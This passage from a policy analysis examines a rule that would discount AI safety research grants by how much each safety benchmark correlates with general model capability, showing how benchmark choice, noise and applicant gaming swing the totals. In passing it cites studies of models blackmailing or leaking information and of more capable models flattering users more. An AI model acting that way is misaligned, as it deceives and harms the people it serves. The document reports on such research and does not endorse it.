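with any negative correlation treated as zero, so that no grant counts for more than its cost. Nobody in this debate has proposed this rule, and it asks more of a rank correlation than the figure can tell. But it is the most direct way to turn the 2024 figures into money, and most of its problems would affect more sophisticated versions too.

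Suppose a government has spent $20 million each on calibration research and robustness research, and an analyst has to choose a benchmark for each. For calibration, the choice is between RMS calibration error, which has a 20.1 percent correlation with general capabilities among chat models, and the Brier score, which has a 95.5 percent correlation. For robustness, it might be between PGD attacks, at −41.8 percent, and ImageNet-A, at 97.9 percent.

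| Calibration measure | Robustness test | Calibration counts as | Robustness counts as | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMS calibration error | PGD | $16.0 million | $20.0 million | $36.0 million |
| Brier score | PGD | $0.9 million | $20.0 million | $20.9 million |
| RMS calibration error | ImageNet-A | $16.0 million | $0.4 million | $16.4 million |
| Brier score | ImageNet-A | $0.9 million | $0.4 million | $1.3 million |

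The grants are the same in every row, but the largest total is about 27 times the smallest. FAS counted NSF's spending in three ways, and its totals differed by a factor of seven. If the government had a target of $40 million, it would have reached 90 percent using the total in the first row and 3 percent using the total in the last.

Changing the formula doesn't help much. Subtracting the square of the correlation instead gives totals from $2.6 million to $39.2 million. Counting grants in full below the 40 percent cut-off and not at all above it gives $40 million in the first row, $20 million in the two middle rows and nothing in the last.

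The analyst could average over several tests. Ren and colleagues report correlations for eight robustness tests, with a mean of 18.3 percent, which would make the robustness grants count as $16.3 million. But if the analyst calculates a weight for each test and then averages the weights, the grants count as $12.7 million, because the negative correlations no longer offset the positive ones. Either figure depends on which tests are included. Three of the eight are kinds of jailbreak, and adding a fourth jailbreak test would raise the total without any change in the research.

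Sampling error makes the discount uncertain even when everyone agrees on the benchmark. The 95 percent interval for the correlation between RMS calibration error and general capabilities runs from about −20 to 55 percent, so the calibration grants could count as anything from $9 million to the full $20 million.

The weights would change sharply with newer data. Wang and colleagues tested whether models avoid blackmail and leaks. The correlation with capability was −45 percent across the first 21 models, 54 percent across six newer ones, and about 1 percent across a further 13. A funder who recalculated the weight from each batch would have counted $20 million of research on this behaviour as $20 million, then $9.2 million, then $19.8 million. Wang and colleagues' 95 percent interval for the change between the original models and the full set includes zero, so the movement may be noise.

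### Letting applicants choose the benchmark

The simplest way to apply the rule would be to let applicants name the benchmark they intend to improve, but they would soon learn to pick one that has a low correlation with capabilities. Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which benchmarks would be uncorrelated, but applicants can look up the correlations once someone publishes them.

Some of this gaming would be harmless or even useful. If a calibration team switched from the Brier score to RMS calibration error to raise its weight, it would be using the better measure for comparing models. But a robustness team could name PGD attacks in its application and then work mostly on recognising ordinary photographs.

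A noisy test is another way to get a high weight. Random error in a benchmark pulls its correlation with everything else towards zero, approximately according to

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between models. (The formula belongs to ordinary correlations and is only a rough guide for rank correlations.) If the true correlation is 80 percent, a perfectly reliable test gives a weight of 0.2. A test with a reliability of 0.5 has an observed correlation of about 57 percent and a weight of 0.43. The worse test more than doubles the amount that counts for a $1 million grant, from $200,000 to about $430,000.

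A funder could prevent this by fixing the benchmarks itself and requiring a minimum reliability. But the funder also has an interest in the answer, because a high weight helps it meet its target. An outside body, such as a national statistics office, would have less reason to favour a particular answer. It would still have to choose between measures that specialists disagree about, and update the benchmarks as new models came out.

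### Negative correlations and the cap

The cap on negative correlations keeps grants from counting for more than their value. Without it, $20 million of robustness grants would count as $28.4 million when judged by PGD, and the government would report $44.3 million of safety spending after paying out $40 million.

But the cap also hides differences that a funder should care about. Sycophancy, with a correlation of −66.8 percent, gets the same weight as a property uncorrelated with capability. If more capable models really do flatter users more, the total understates how urgent research on sycophancy is. That would be a reason to give the research more money, but not to count each dollar more than once.

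The sign of the correlation can also depend on the project's purpose. WMDP's cybersecurity questions have a correlation of −86 percent because Ren and colleagues count ignorance as safe, so a project to remove such knowledge from models would count in full. A project to help defenders find weaknesses in their own software might use very similar questions, but count right answers as safe and receive a weight of 0.14. The lower weight makes some sense, since more capable models should be better at finding weaknesses anyway. But it gives cyber defence almost no value, even when a hospital or water company couldn't otherwise get the tools.

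### Projects without a benchmark

An analyst would learn very little about NSF's own safety programme by applying the rule. Of the 11 projects in the first round, only one has a near match among the benchmarks in the 2024 analysis. In that project, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and the University of Illinois are working on ways to check and enforce safety constraints in AI systems that generate sequences, partly to prevent bias and discrimination. Discrim-Eval, which has a correlation of 33.2 percent, might serve as the benchmark for that work. The Wisconsin project on unusual data belongs to anomaly detection, which Ren and colleagues left out because it had no established benchmark. A Harvard project seeks mathematical guarantees for generative AI, and most of the others concern robots, vehicles or control systems.

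The analyst would therefore have to assume a default weight for the other ten grants, and the total would depend almost entirely on it. If all 11 grants were the same size, the $10.9 million would count as $10.6 million with a default of 1, and as less than $0.7 million with a default of 0.

Neither default gives applicants a good incentive. With a default of 1, they would do better not to measure anything, because a benchmark can only lower their weight. A default of 0 would remove theory from the total, along with the first project in any new field, including a project to build the missing benchmark. A default in the middle is less harmful, but it has no more basis than the 40 percent in climate budgets.

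### When success lowers the weight

The rule's most serious fault is that it can penalise research for working. Ren and colleagues want researchers to look for techniques that make safety improve with scale, but such a technique raises the correlation with general capabilities.

If resistance to some kind of jailbreak has no correlation with capability, $20 million of research on it counts in full. The researchers could then find a training method that works better on more capable models, and every developer could adopt it. If that raised the correlation to 90 percent, the weight would fall to 0.1. If the analyst then recalculated past totals, the research would count as $2 million because it solved the problem, but it would still count as $20 million if it had failed.

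The lower weight is reasonable for later grants but not for the old one. An analyst can avoid this mistake by setting each grant's weight on the day of the award and never revising it.

A fixed weight has its own drawback, because a four-year grant would keep a correlation calculated from models that developers had replaced by its second year. Fixing the weight also wouldn't help when the success came before the award. Suppose early grants found a good technique that made a property correlate with capability, and a new team has an entirely different idea that would make failures a hundred times rarer still. The new grant would start with a weight of 0.1 because of other people's success.

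NSF would consider its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme a success if developers could explain why their systems were safe to use in unpredictable environments and back the explanation with rigorous evidence. This definition doesn't depend on correlation with capability, so a technique that every large model later used would still count as a success.

Once a project has results, a funder could also replace the correlation with the share of the gain that remains at fixed capability. In the earlier example, a method gained 18 points, 10 of them through extra capability, so its weight would be 8/18, or 44 percent. Later adoption by other developers wouldn't change that figure, provided the analyst kept the original trend. The weight still wouldn't measure the size of the improvement, since a method that gained only two points, neither of them through extra capability, would count in full.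 And because NSF grantees have until 120 days after a grant ends to file their final reports, the figure for a four-year project would arrive more than four years after the analyst needed it for the total.
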